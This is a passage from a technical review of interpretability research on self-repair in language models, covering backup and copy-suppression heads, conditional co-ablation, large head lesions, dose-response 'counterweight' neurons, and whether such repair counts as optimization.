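Even on average, the three smaller models favoured the right name slightly more after the damage than before it. The two largest recovered only about a third of the loss. If self-repair were a general ability to return to good predictions, we might expect more capable models to have more of it.

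The small models overshot for different reasons. At 410M, most of the repair came from copy suppression heads that subtracted less. At 1B, these heads contributed nothing, and one backup head supplied nearly all of the positive response from attention heads. Gupta and colleagues attribute the decline in repair with model size partly to larger models having less suppression to reduce. The copy suppression heads they identified lower the gap by about 25% of its intact value at 410M, but by about 5% at 12B.

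Larger models still have components that protect the answer. In the 12B model, the attention heads outside the damaged and copy suppression groups together added only 0.07 logits. But when Gupta and colleagues held 34 of the responding heads at their intact outputs, the damaged model lost a further 0.30 logits. This may be because helpful and harmful changes in many heads largely cancel, much like the small changes Rushing and Nanda found among neurons. Gupta and colleagues leave this to future work.

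Normalization contributed between 1% and 15% of the direct loss in these models, less than the roughly 30% for ordinary text. The choice of measure may explain part of the difference. The gap between the two names is only about 4 or 5 logits, so dividing by a smaller number adds less to it than to one token's logit measured against the average of the whole vocabulary. On a task with true and false statements, Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they examined to normalization.

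In another follow-up, *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) investigated why training produces the hydra effect. They tracked the effect through the training of OLMo-1B, an open language model. At each stage, they zeroed one layer and measured whether the next layer gave more support to the correct token. Early in training, the compensation occurred in the deeper layers, but by the end it was concentrated in the middle ones.

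Rohweder and colleagues also trained models on two kinds of artificial text. In the first, each token depended only on the few tokens before it, and the model showed no hydra effect. In the second, a grammar arranged tokens into sentences and sentences into documents, each with its own preferred vocabulary. The model trained on the second kind compensated even more than OLMo-1B. They argue that text with layers of structure gives a model several separate clues to the same hidden fact, such as which document the text comes from. In their account, training builds a separate unit to use each clue, so when one unit is missing, the others still indicate that fact.

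This would make the hydra effect a form of spare circuitry, and it could explain why a model is robust to damage that never occurs in use: the units exist because they improve predictions, and robustness is a side effect. However, the theory predicts more self-repair than has been observed. One of its theorems states that removing one of two such units leaves the correct token's logit, on average, at least as high as before. Among the heads Rushing and Nanda studied, even those with clear self-repair usually left a loss when removed. The theorem assumes that each further unit adds less than the one before it, but this would only reduce the loss from a missing unit, not eliminate it by itself.

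### A change of mind about intention

When Rushing and Nanda first found self-repair, they assumed it was intentional, as if training had built something for the purpose. They began to doubt this because normalization repairs part of the damage simply by dividing by the length of the stream, which ablation changes. An ablated network may also contain combinations of activations that no input could produce and that it never encountered in training. Rushing and Nanda now think that many other cases of apparent repair could be equally uninteresting consequences of these unusual activations. They don't claim that all of them are, and they discuss their iterative inference hypothesis as a possible explanation for some of the rest.

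Results on ordinary text also changed the interpretation of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small. The usual division into name movers and backups comes from one type of sentence. On more varied text, the backup heads sometimes copy names in the intact model too. Copying names is therefore part of their normal function, and removing the name movers creates a situation in which they do it.

Some heads seem to have no such substitutes. Rushing and Nanda mention previous-token heads, which carry information from each token to the next position, and induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it, such as "Potter" after "Harry Potter ... Harry". Rushing and Nanda suggest these operations may be so basic that the same heads perform them on every prompt. If a forward pass had a general tendency to return to good predictions,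 damage to such widely used heads should be among the first things it corrected.

Rushing and Nanda describe this observation as anecdotal, and their measure isn't well suited to testing it for every type of head because it covers only the repair of direct effects. A previous-token head contributes much of its effect by passing information to later heads, so its direct effect captures little of what the network loses when the head is removed. To find out whether later layers can replace that information, researchers would have to measure what the later heads can still do after the removal.

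## Removing several components at once

One explanation of self-repair is redundancy, meaning that a network keeps its answer after losing a component because other components, called spares, can do the same job. If so, removing the main component and its spares together should destroy the behaviour, and removing only the spares should have little effect as long as the main component works.

Three of the invented systems described earlier show how much we can learn from these predictions: the two copies with a cap, the main component with its 0.7 backup, and the early component with its 70% eraser. The table gives the loss of output after each removal. In the final column, the main part is removed and the other part is frozen at what it wrote in the intact run.

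| System | Main part removed | Other part removed | Both removed | Main part removed, other part frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies with a cap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Main component and backup | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Early component and eraser | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.3 | 1 |

Both predictions hold for the copies and for the backup, but they fail for the eraser, because removing it alone raises the output. Joint removal can therefore distinguish spares from erasure, but it can't distinguish passive copies, which don't respond to the damage, from a backup that switches on. Freezing can distinguish these two because it keeps a backup from switching on but has no effect on a copy, which wouldn't have changed anyway.

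A 2016 study of image classifiers supports a passive account. Veit and colleagues deleted layers from trained classifiers in which each layer adds its output to a running sum. According to McGrath and colleagues, the study showed that these networks behave like collections of shallower networks, most of the paths that matter are short, and layers often don't depend on one another. With two such layers, information can skip both, go through either one, or go through both, which makes four paths. Each further layer doubles the number of paths, and deleting a layer halves it. The remaining paths never went through the deleted layer, so they can work as before. This could explain why a network survives the loss of a layer, but not why attention layer 20 of Chinchilla 7B contributed more after an earlier layer was removed.

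### Name movers and their backups

Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name movers and the eight backups on Wang and colleagues' list as separate groups, and then all eleven heads together, on the name task in GPT-2 Small. In the intact model, the gap between the two names was 2.57 logits.

| Heads removed | Sum of the losses when removed one at a time | Loss when removed together | Gap left |
|---|---|---|---|
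| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 | 2.29 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 | 2.27 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

Removing all eleven heads together causes a loss almost twice the sum of their separate losses. For a random set of the same size, the joint loss was close to the sum. Removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 logits when the name movers are working and 1.02 when they have been removed.

The same subtraction can be done with the two groups swapped. Removing the name movers reduces the gap by 0.28 logits when the backups work and by 1.00 when they don't. These losses alone don't show which group is the main heads and which is the spares. The name movers are called the main heads because they directly contribute 2.52 logits to the gap in the intact model, while the backups contribute 0.57.

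With all eleven heads removed, about 49% of the gap remains and the model still gets 71% of the prompts right. The prediction that joint removal destroys the behaviour is therefore wrong, at least for this list of spares. The list may be missing some spares because its cutoff was arbitrary. Gong and colleagues found two more candidates, heads 11.1 and 11.6, by looking for heads that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little in the intact model.

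### A search for spares

Finding spares is difficult because a perfect spare looks useless as long as the main component works. Ablating it changes nothing, just as ablating an irrelevant head changes nothing. Gong and colleagues therefore developed a method called conditional co-ablation, which looks for heads that become more important after a given set of heads is gone. For the name task, the procedure is as follows:

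1. Run the intact model on 96 prompts and record the logits at the last token.
2. Ablate each of the other 141 heads alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the three name movers together and record the new logits.
4. Keep the name movers ablated, ablate each of the 141 heads as well, and record the further change.
5. Score each head by the size of the change in step 4 minus the size of the change in step 2, and rank the heads by this score.

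The size of a change takes in the whole vocabulary, not just the two names. If $v_t$ is the change in the logit of token $t$ and $p_t$ is the token's probability in the intact run, then

$$\text{size}(v) = \sum_t p_t\,(v_t - \bar v)^2, \qquad \bar v = \sum_t p_t v_t,$$

averaged over the prompts. This is the variance of the change, with likely tokens counting for more. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves it at zero, as it should.

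A backup gets a high score because removing it matters more when the main head is missing. An eraser gets a low one, since it has less to erase. But a passive copy gets a high score too. Gong and colleagues' own proof that ordinary ablation can miss a spare uses a system of this kind, which in simplified form is

$$y = m + (1-m)\,b.$$

Here $m$ is 1 when the main path works and 0 when it doesn't, and $b$ is the spare's output. The spare always writes 1, but its output only counts when $m$ is 0, so the spare becomes important when the main path fails even though its output stays the same.

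Gong and colleagues tested the ranking by checking whether the eight known backups came out near the top. They used ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating them scored 0.603 in the intact model and 0.758 with the name movers removed. Conditional co-ablation, which ranks heads by the difference between these two effects, scored 0.941. The best standard gradient-based method for the intact model scored 0.665 in the paper's tables, though the abstract gives 0.815 for the strongest such method. The top of the co-ablation ranking was less accurate, with four of the eight backups among the first eight heads and six among the first twenty.

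These backups are fairly easy to find without ablation. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads by how closely the size of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers in the intact model, and this scored 0.93. Ranking them by how much they attend to the right name scored 0.96. The proof concerns a spare that has no effect until it is needed, whereas the backups in GPT-2 Small have some effect before then.

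The ranking depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, damage caused and how far they shifted the output. With these sets removed, the known backups ranked slightly below average, with a score of about 0.40. Removing the heads that steer the name movers' attention away from the repeated name did far more damage, 1.31 logits, but the score was only 0.688. So the eight backups don't react to damage in general, although we might expect them to if they were part of a general mechanism for restoring a good prediction. Other heads could still make up for other losses, but this test wouldn't detect them.

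### Whether the spares respond

The backups changed their output after the name movers were removed. The direct contribution of all eight to the gap rose by 1.11 logits, from 0.57 to 1.68, with head 10.6, for instance, going from 0.07 to 0.21. The other 133 heads together accounted for another 1.16 logits of the heads' compensation, going from −0.77 to +0.39. Some of that 1.16 must come from weaker opposition by the negative name movers. Some of both increases may come from normalization, because each run used its own divisor.

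However, normalization doesn't explain why the backups became more important. When Gong and colleagues fixed the normalization divisors throughout the network at their values from the intact model, the backups kept 81% of the increase in their scores, and the ROC-AUC rose to 0.983.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the backups' response matters. They removed the name movers and froze the backups by patching in their outputs from the intact run, so they couldn't respond. The gap fell by a further 0.57 logits, to about 1.72. This rules out purely passive duplication, in which freezing would have had no effect. It also shows that the response of these heads isn't essential, since about two thirds of the intact gap remained without it. The loss is smaller than the 1.11 logits the backups had gained, presumably because later components change when the backups are frozen.

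A large loss from freezing doesn't prove that a head is a backup. Freezing the top eight heads from conditional co-ablation caused a loss of 0.90 logits, but freezing the top eight from the best standard method caused a loss of 1.36, and none of those is a known backup. A third set, chosen by how much each head's direct contribution changed, caused a loss of 1.62 and often included negative name mover 10.7. This can happen because freezing an eraser, like the one in the first table, keeps it subtracting as much as it did in the intact run. That causes a loss, just as keeping a backup inactive does.

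The backups' importance rises gradually as more name movers are removed. Ablating a backup causes an average loss of 0.046 logits in the intact model, and 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102 after one, two and three name movers are removed. The backups therefore don't seem to switch on suddenly when the last name mover is removed, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that such heads never switch on at all.

### Induction in other models

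Only GPT-2 Small has a published list of backup heads, so Gong and colleagues needed a different test for other models. They used induction, in which a model sees a sequence of random tokens twice and should predict the second copy from the first. In eight models from six families, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by conditional co-ablation. They compared the resulting damage with that from removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

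Removing the chosen heads did more damage in all eight models. The ratio ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B, and it was about 3 in Llama 3.1 8B. This shows that the method finds heads that matter for induction, but not that they are spares. The comparison doesn't subtract the damage that removing the ten heads would do if the first four still worked, so heads that were important all along would also score well. Removing the next strongest induction heads did more damage than removing the chosen ones in three of the models. Removing the heads with the largest effect in the intact model also did more damage in three.

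In a more direct test of repair, also on GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues removed groups of heads with four different roles, including induction heads, and froze each remaining head in turn to measure how much it contributed to the repair. The conditional scores agreed with this measure in 11 of 12 cases, but only weakly. The average rank correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, and for induction heads it was 0.19. This is some evidence against Rushing and Nanda's impression that induction heads have no substitutes, though it gives little indication of how much of the loss the substitutes make up.

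### Lesions of up to 578 heads

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) removed much larger sets of heads and studied what the models wrote. The study asked 11 models to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The aim was to find sets of heads whose removal made the answers resemble the speech of people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. A classifier trained on transcripts of such speech labeled the answers as aphasic speech, ordinary speech or scrambled machine text.

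The search targeted aphasia of any type, Broca's aphasia (broken, effortful speech) and Wernicke's aphasia (fluent speech with little content). For each target, the researchers first zeroed each head on its own and ranked the heads by the resulting classifier probability for that target. They then removed heads together in that order until the probability passed 0.5, and put back any that turned out to be unnecessary. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and target, with sets of 1 to 578 heads.

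Fifty of the 54 sets contained two or more heads, and no single head in any of these sets produced the effect. This follows largely from the method, which adds a second head only if the first isn't enough, so it isn't strong evidence of redundancy. The results for single heads are more informative. In Llama-2-13B-chat, removing any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left the Cinderella story unchanged word for word. But this doesn't show that anything made up for the loss, because the models always wrote the token with the highest score, after a penalty for repetition. The text stays the same as long as the same token still scores highest at each step, however much its logit falls.

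The researchers then restored the heads' intact outputs while the model read the prompt, but kept the heads disabled while it wrote its answer. Restoring all the heads in a set this way stopped the answer from resembling the target for 53 of the 54 lesions. Restoring a single head did the same for 3,579 of the 4,600 heads in these sets, but the classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled text and only 13% as ordinary speech. Results were similar on 15 short questions from a test for aphasia. The intact models answered a median of 8.5 correctly and the lesioned models 4. Restoring all the heads raised the lesioned models' median to 8, while restoring the best single head raised it only to 5.5.

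Restoring just one head in a set usually didn't bring back normal speech. If the heads were full spares for one another, any one of them should have been enough, just as either copy is enough in the capped system. The heads seem either to do different parts of the work or to do too little of it alone. But the researchers chose the sets for the kind of breakdown they caused, not because the heads did the same job. They also didn't measure whether the remaining heads changed their outputs, so the study is better evidence of how widely a language ability is spread over a network than of self-repair.

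### Where spares could come from

Dropout was an obvious possible explanation for self-repair. A network that relied on a single head for a task would make mistakes whenever dropout disabled that head, so training would favour a second head that could do the same thing. McGrath and colleagues credit this hypothesis to Wang and colleagues and consider it disproved, because Chinchilla 7B shows the hydra effect but was trained without dropout or any method that skips whole layers at random. Dropout might still make self-repair stronger, and training the same model with and without it would test this.

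McGrath and colleagues suggest another possibility, which they call "natural dropout". The updates that improve a network during training might occasionally break one of its components. A network with spare components would then lose less performance, so training could favour it. They stress that this is a conjecture.

Components sometimes lose their function during training. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the heads of Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to work as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9 lost its ability to continue sequences, such as going from "Thursday" to "Friday", just as head 11.0 got better at it. The model's performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.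 Tigges and colleagues think self-repair may have contributed to this, but they didn't test it.

The replacement that Tigges and colleagues observed in the Pythia models is a different process from self-repair, because the weights changed along the way. The saved versions they compared are mostly 1,000 updates apart, so another head could have learned the job after the first one lost it. The other head may also have learned it first, and training then let the original drift because it was no longer needed. One could separate these cases by ablating head 4.6 in the last saved version where it still works. If the heads that later replace it compensate immediately, they were already backups.

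Repeating this over several training runs would show whether backups regularly appear after a head has failed. Some evidence suggests that the timing would be regular. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) reports that heads attending to the previous token emerged at similar points in training across runs of Pythia-14M that differed only in their random seed. But that result doesn't cover when backup heads appear.

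Backup components could also arise without any benefit from robustness. McGrath and colleagues mention superposition as a possible cause, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them share directions. They don't say how it would produce self-repair, but a network that packs many functions into few heads might also spread each function over several heads. If so, we would expect backup heads to do other work in the intact model, and the backups in GPT-2 Small do sometimes copy names on ordinary text. Robustness would also be a side effect in Rohweder and colleagues' account, in which separate units learn separate clues to the same hidden fact.

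If either kind of dropout is responsible for the spares, training selected them because they limit damage. Self-repair would then have a purpose in the sense that a bottle cap has one, but that wouldn't make the forward pass an optimizing system. A spare can limit damage even if it responds to only one kind of loss and never corrects an answer that is wrong for another reason.

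## Varying the size of the disturbance

Nearly all the experiments so far compare two conditions, one where a component works normally and one where its signal is gone. Suppose a later unit lowers the right answer's logit by 0.5 in the first condition and by 0.1 in the second. The unit may have switched to a new level once the signal became weak enough, or its effect may change in proportion to the signal. Two measurements can't distinguish these possibilities, because a step and a straight line can both pass through the same two points.

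Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the disturbance along their scale, which runs from +1 (intact) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They call a position on this scale a dose, written λ. The invented numbers below illustrate how the extra doses help.

| Dose | Contribution of a proportional unit | Contribution of a switching unit |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.5 | −0.5 |
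| +0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| −1 (opposite signal) | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Both units go from −0.5 to −0.1 when deletion removes the signal. With the signal at half strength, the proportional unit is at −0.3, while the switching unit is still at −0.5.

Ordinary ablation also gives different prompts different doses. Replacing name mover 9.6 in GPT-2 Small with its average output gives a typical dose close to 0, but for 40% of prompt pairs the dose falls outside the range from −1 to +1. When researchers resample from an even mix of true and false statements, half the replacements come from a statement of the same kind, so the dose is near +1 and little changes. The rest come from the opposite kind, which puts the dose near −1 and makes the component carry the wrong signal. Averaging over such a mixture of doses could easily hide a step in the model's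 response.

### The neurons behind a verdict

Ahmad and colleagues asked instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the margin, which is the average logit for spellings of the right verdict minus the average for spellings of the wrong one. They kept only pairs in which the intact model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs per model.

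They used the weights alone to pick units whose output strongly raised or lowered the logits of words related to truth, such as "true", "fake" or the Chinese word for "wrong". A unit could be a neuron, one channel of an attention head's output, or a fixed combination of such parts. They tested separately whether the model's verdict depends on a unit, because the weights show only what it outputs.

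In each model, the verdict depends heavily on one or two neurons, which Ahmad and colleagues call the core. They replaced the core's activations with those from the partner statement, a dose of −1, and the model's total margin fell by 52.7% (Llama) to 56.6% (Mistral). They take this drop as the core's share of the verdict. This is probably an overestimate, because the replacement adds a signal for the wrong answer as well as removing the one for the right answer. If the margin falls roughly in proportion to the dose, removing the signal alone would lower it by only about half as much.

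To measure a later unit at a given dose, they nested one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose λ on one statement and record the margin.
2. Run the partner statement with its own core at dose λ too, so that the two cores are equally far from their midpoint on opposite sides, and save the later unit's activation.
3. Return to the first statement, keep the core at dose λ, put the saved activation into the later unit, and record the margin again.

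The unit's contribution E(λ) is the first margin minus the second. It is positive when the unit moves the model toward the right verdict at that dose and negative when the unit moves it away. E(λ) is a total effect, so it includes how components after the unit respond to it.

The second step is important at dose 0, where the core has the same activation on both statements and so gives the later unit no information about which one is true. If the unit still contributes to the verdict, it must be getting that information from somewhere other than the core.

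### A straight line

Across the range from −1 to +1, the contributions came close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

The first term is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope γ gives the direction and strength of the unit's response to the core. For the invented proportional unit above, own is −0.1 and γ is −0.4, so the contribution in the intact run is −0.1 − 0.4 = −0.5. At dose 0 the second term vanishes, leaving −0.1. At dose −1 the second term changes sign, and the unit contributes −0.1 + 0.4 = +0.3.

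Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative slope a counterweight, because it pushes against the core's signal. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the signal on and contributes less when the signal weakens. Of the 81 units the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and of these 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The proportion might be quite different among units that don't write words about truth.

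They fitted each line to three doses (+1, 0 and −1), then tested its predictions at +0.5 and −0.5. Each unit had one slope but separate intercepts for true and false statements, since it may get more information from elsewhere about one kind than the other. The predictions explained 65% of the variation in Mistral, 80% in Gemma and about 90% in Llama and Qwen (out-of-sample R² of 0.65 to 0.91). With a single intercept, the predictions for Mistral were worse than guessing each unit's average.

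A typical prediction missed by about 9% of the unit's range. A line fitted to the invented switching unit at the same three doses would miss that unit's value at +0.5 by about 40% of its range. So most of these units don't have one sharp threshold. But the measurements are averages over hundreds of pairs, so a unit that switched at a different dose on each statement could also produce a smooth average.

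Between −1 and +1, the response is close to linear but bends slightly. Straight segments between neighbouring measurements predicted the responses at the two extra doses with about a quarter of the single line's squared error, and a curve through the three fitted points had even less error. Outside this range, the line fails for most units because the response levels off. Only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines beyond −1.

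### A coupling that is already there

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the counterweight was already opposing the core before the ablation. In their account, ablating a component releases the counterweight without switching anything on, and researchers call the resulting loss of opposition repair.

The weights provide some evidence for this. Each unit reads from certain directions in the residual stream, and the core writes in one direction. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely each unit's read directions align with the core's write direction, compared with 2,000 random readers in the same layer. Units with better alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicts the order of the slopes better than their values. It also correlates with a unit's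 overall effect in the intact run about as well as with the slope. Still, the correlation with slope would be a strange coincidence if the response were only a product of the intervention.

The coupling also predates instruction training, since the same prominent counterweights responded in the base models of all four families.

Normalization doesn't explain the response either. It accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one in each of three models, and changing the divisor can't turn opposition into support. Rushing and Nanda found a larger share, but this doesn't contradict the result because they deleted heads, whereas a swap replaces one signal with another.

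The counterweights also respond to a different kind of disturbance. Ahmad and colleagues trained small changes across all layers that pushed the verdict in one direction or the other. They compared 31 units that had opposed the verdict or contributed nothing to it. Fifteen came to support it under the swap, the trained changes and a combination of the two, although for some the swap had to go well beyond −1.

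These results cover one task and one answer position, the token right after "Answer:". A true/false verdict suits the method unusually well because it has only two possible answers, so a single number can describe the core's signal. With many possible answers, each later unit could respond to a different aspect of the signal, and no single dose would apply to all of them.

### The name movers again

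Ahmad and colleagues ran a second test on the name task in GPT-2 Small, where other researchers had already identified the heads involved. They used pairs of sentences in which the two names are swapped. They varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 together and measured the ten heads of the known circuit in later layers. Seven of the ten respond in proportion to the dose, all as counterweights, and five of those seven are on Wang and colleagues' list of backups.

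Head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, responded nonlinearly. It seems to receive much of the name movers' signal through head 10.7, the other negative name mover. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of 10.7 together with the name movers, 11.10's response became linear and its slope nearly quadrupled.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) studied the same circuit by removal. They replaced a head's output with the output it produces on a sentence with three unrelated names, then measured how much the gap between the right and wrong names fell, both in the intact model and with the name movers ablated. The table compares the change in each head's effect with that head's slope.

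| Head | Usual label | Slope (Ahmad and colleagues) | Change in effect without the name movers (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | 0.02 at most, in either direction |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 (not reliable) | +0.10 |
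| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 (not reliable) | 0.02 at most, in either direction |

The heads with the steepest slopes gained the most, as expected from a standing coupling. More surprisingly, heads 10.1 and 10.10 hardly changed even though both are on the list of backups, so some heads on the list may not back up anything.

The same comparison is a reason not to treat the coupling as one fixed number. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed name mover 9.9 from the intact run, the gap fell by only 0.29 logits. When they instead put its intact output into a run on the sentence with unrelated names, the gap grew by 2.58. If a later head always cancelled 70% of the name mover's output, these two numbers would be equal, because 30% of the signal would remain in both cases. They may differ partly because head 10.7 suppresses a name by attending to it, and it can't attend to "Mary" in a sentence that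 doesn't contain it. The slope therefore describes the response along a path between two particular prompts, and it may be quite different when the rest of the network is doing something else.

### Heads that look dormant

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers are gone, which is compatible with a standing coupling. Suppose a head has an own term of +0.3 and a slope of −0.3 (again, invented numbers). In the intact run the two terms cancel and the head contributes nothing. At dose 0 it contributes 0.3. Anyone who measured only these two conditions would call the head dormant, although it responds to the name movers at every dose.

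Head 10.2 may be a real example. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its effect was 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 without the name movers. Yet its slope is reliably negative, so it responds even to small changes in the name movers' signal.

Head 10.6 is harder to explain this way. Its effect grew by 0.10 in the experiment by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, but in the dose experiment its slope was too close to zero to be reliable. Ahmad and colleagues didn't vary the dose of the third name mover, head 10.0, but that can't account for the difference. Head 10.0 is in the same layer as 10.6, so its output never reaches 10.6.

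The design of the dose experiment may explain this. Exchanging two names changes which name the name movers copy, but they copy a name in both sentences. If their output also carries a general trace that a name has been copied, that trace stays the same at every dose, whereas ablation removes it. A head held back by such a trace, as McDougall and colleagues' results suggest most backups are, would respond the same way at every dose but still become active after ablation. The dose experiment therefore can't detect one of the more plausible kinds of backup.

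The backup heads become gradually more important as more name movers are removed, but this also doesn't show whether each head responds gradually. The average over eight heads could look gradual even if each one switched on at a different point.

Ahmad and colleagues accept that their law doesn't cover units that have almost no coupling in the intact model and become active only after an ablation. They call this genuine gating and say their results don't rule it out. A coupling already present in the intact model better explains the counterweights they measured, but it is too early to say the same of every backup head.

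### Whether passive repair can count

Under Flint's definition, self-repair can still count as optimization even if it is only the release of a coupling that was already there. *The ground of optimization* counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimizing system, even though gravity and the slope act on the ball the whole time and nothing switches on when someone pushes it. It also doesn't matter whether training produced the coupling for the sake of repair, because, according to the essay, people discover optimizing systems rather than design them.

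Many devices built to hold a target value also rely on a connection that is always active. In a steam engine's governor, weights spin faster as the engine speeds up, which closes the steam valve. The weights and valve are linked at every speed, and this lets the governor correct the engine. A controller that did nothing until a part broke would be a worse example of optimization, because it couldn't correct ordinary errors.

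Nagel's account is stricter about passive systems. It excludes the ball because the ball's position and the shape of the bowl fix the restoring force. A counterweight isn't excluded merely because its weights and the current residual stream fix what it writes. A healthy body's nerves and muscles also fix how it responds to cold, and Nagel counts shivering as directed at a goal because the link between cold and muscles can fail, leaving the muscles motionless in the cold. Researchers can break the link in a network too, by changing the core and freezing the counterweight at its intact value. They can't separate the final divisor from the stream in this way without replacing the normalization step, because the divisor is by definition a measure of the stream's size. So Nagel's independence requirement probably excludes repair by normalization and admits repair by counterweights.

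Passivity is therefore the wrong reason to reject self-repair as optimization. A governor and a constantly applied brake can both respond linearly to speed, but only the governor acts to restore a particular speed.

### Back to an answer or against a signal

The linear law provides a way to look for such a target. Suppose a unit restored the core's signal to its intact strength, with a force proportional to what was missing. Its contribution would be

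$$E(\lambda) = g(1-\lambda) = g - g\lambda,$$

where $g$ is a positive number. It would contribute nothing in the intact run and $g$ when the signal was gone. A pure eraser would contribute $-g\lambda$, so it would oppose the right answer in the intact run and contribute nothing at dose 0. Both have the slope $-g$, and only the own term distinguishes them. It is positive for the restoring unit and zero for the eraser.

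The values below come from the lines that Ahmad and colleagues fitted and are averaged over true and false statements. The first four are for the counterweights they feature, one per model, and the last is for an exception.

| Neuron | Slope | Intact (+1) | No signal (0) | Opposite signal (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, layer 23, no. 8972 | −0.03 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Gemma, layer 38, no. 7088 | −0.73 | −0.94 | −0.22 | +0.51 |
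| Qwen, layer 27, no. 13033 | −1.16 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Mistral, layer 31, no. 8773 | −0.40 | −0.79 | −0.39 | +0.01 |
| Mistral, layer 24, no. 4907 | −0.09 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

When the core's signal is erased (dose 0), the four featured neurons still oppose the right verdict, but less than before, as we would expect. They support it only when the core favours the wrong verdict strongly enough, which for the neuron in Qwen takes a dose beyond −1. About two thirds of the 52 counterweights still lower the right answer at dose 0.

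The push on the ball disappears at the bottom of the valley. For a pure eraser, that point is where the core favours neither verdict. For the four featured counterweights, it is further along, at doses of roughly −0.5, −0.3, −1.5 and −1, where the core already favours the wrong verdict. If these units have a target at all, it isn't the right answer, and it differs between them.

The second Mistral neuron behaves much more like the restoring unit. It contributes almost nothing in the intact run, and its contribution grows as the core's signal weakens and then reverses. At dose 0, however, it still contributes less than 2% of the average intact margin.

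Erasure also explains only part of the recovery in the name task. Head 11.2 lowered the gap between the names by 0.36 in the intact model but raised it by 0.24 once the name movers were removed, and head 10.2 also supported the right name more after the removal. These heads have their own access to information about the right name, so they are closer to the restoring unit than the true/false counterweights are. But that access doesn't make them error correctors, because most backups don't seem to respond to how strongly the model already predicts the name.

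At dose −1, a fairly severe disturbance, all four models still favoured the right answer on average, in large part because nearly half the margin didn't depend on the core. The counterweights' effect varied widely. In Gemma, removing the featured neuron's contribution at this dose reduced the remaining margin by 31% on true statements and 22% on false ones. In Llama, it reduced the margin on true statements by less than 2%. In Qwen, it increased that margin, because the neuron was still pushing toward the wrong answer. At −3, the average verdict was wrong in all four models, even though most of the featured neurons were by then pushing toward the right answer.

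Ahmad and colleagues never raised the dose above +1, so they didn't test whether the counterweights also counteract an excess of the right signal. They also left out every pair in which the model misjudged a statement. When the core causes such a mistake, an eraser should weaken the wrong verdict by opposing the core, just as it does when the core is right, without any information about which verdict is true.

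## Corrections between neighbouring layers in undisturbed runs

Ablating or swapping a component can put a network in a state that no input would produce, and some self-repair may occur only in such states. Measurements of ordinary runs avoid this problem, and they should show signs of correction if later layers routinely correct earlier ones.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues looked for such signs in seven families of open models in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026; earlier version presented at NeurIPS 2025). They define a layer's contribution as everything its attention heads and MLP add to the residual stream at one token position. On about 100,000 tokens of text, they compared every layer's contribution with every other layer's using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

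### Layers that write against the one before

If layers only added to each other's outputs, the cosines would be positive or close to zero. But in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and some pairs were as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly had outputs that were at right angles or pointed in similar directions. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each network. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show it.

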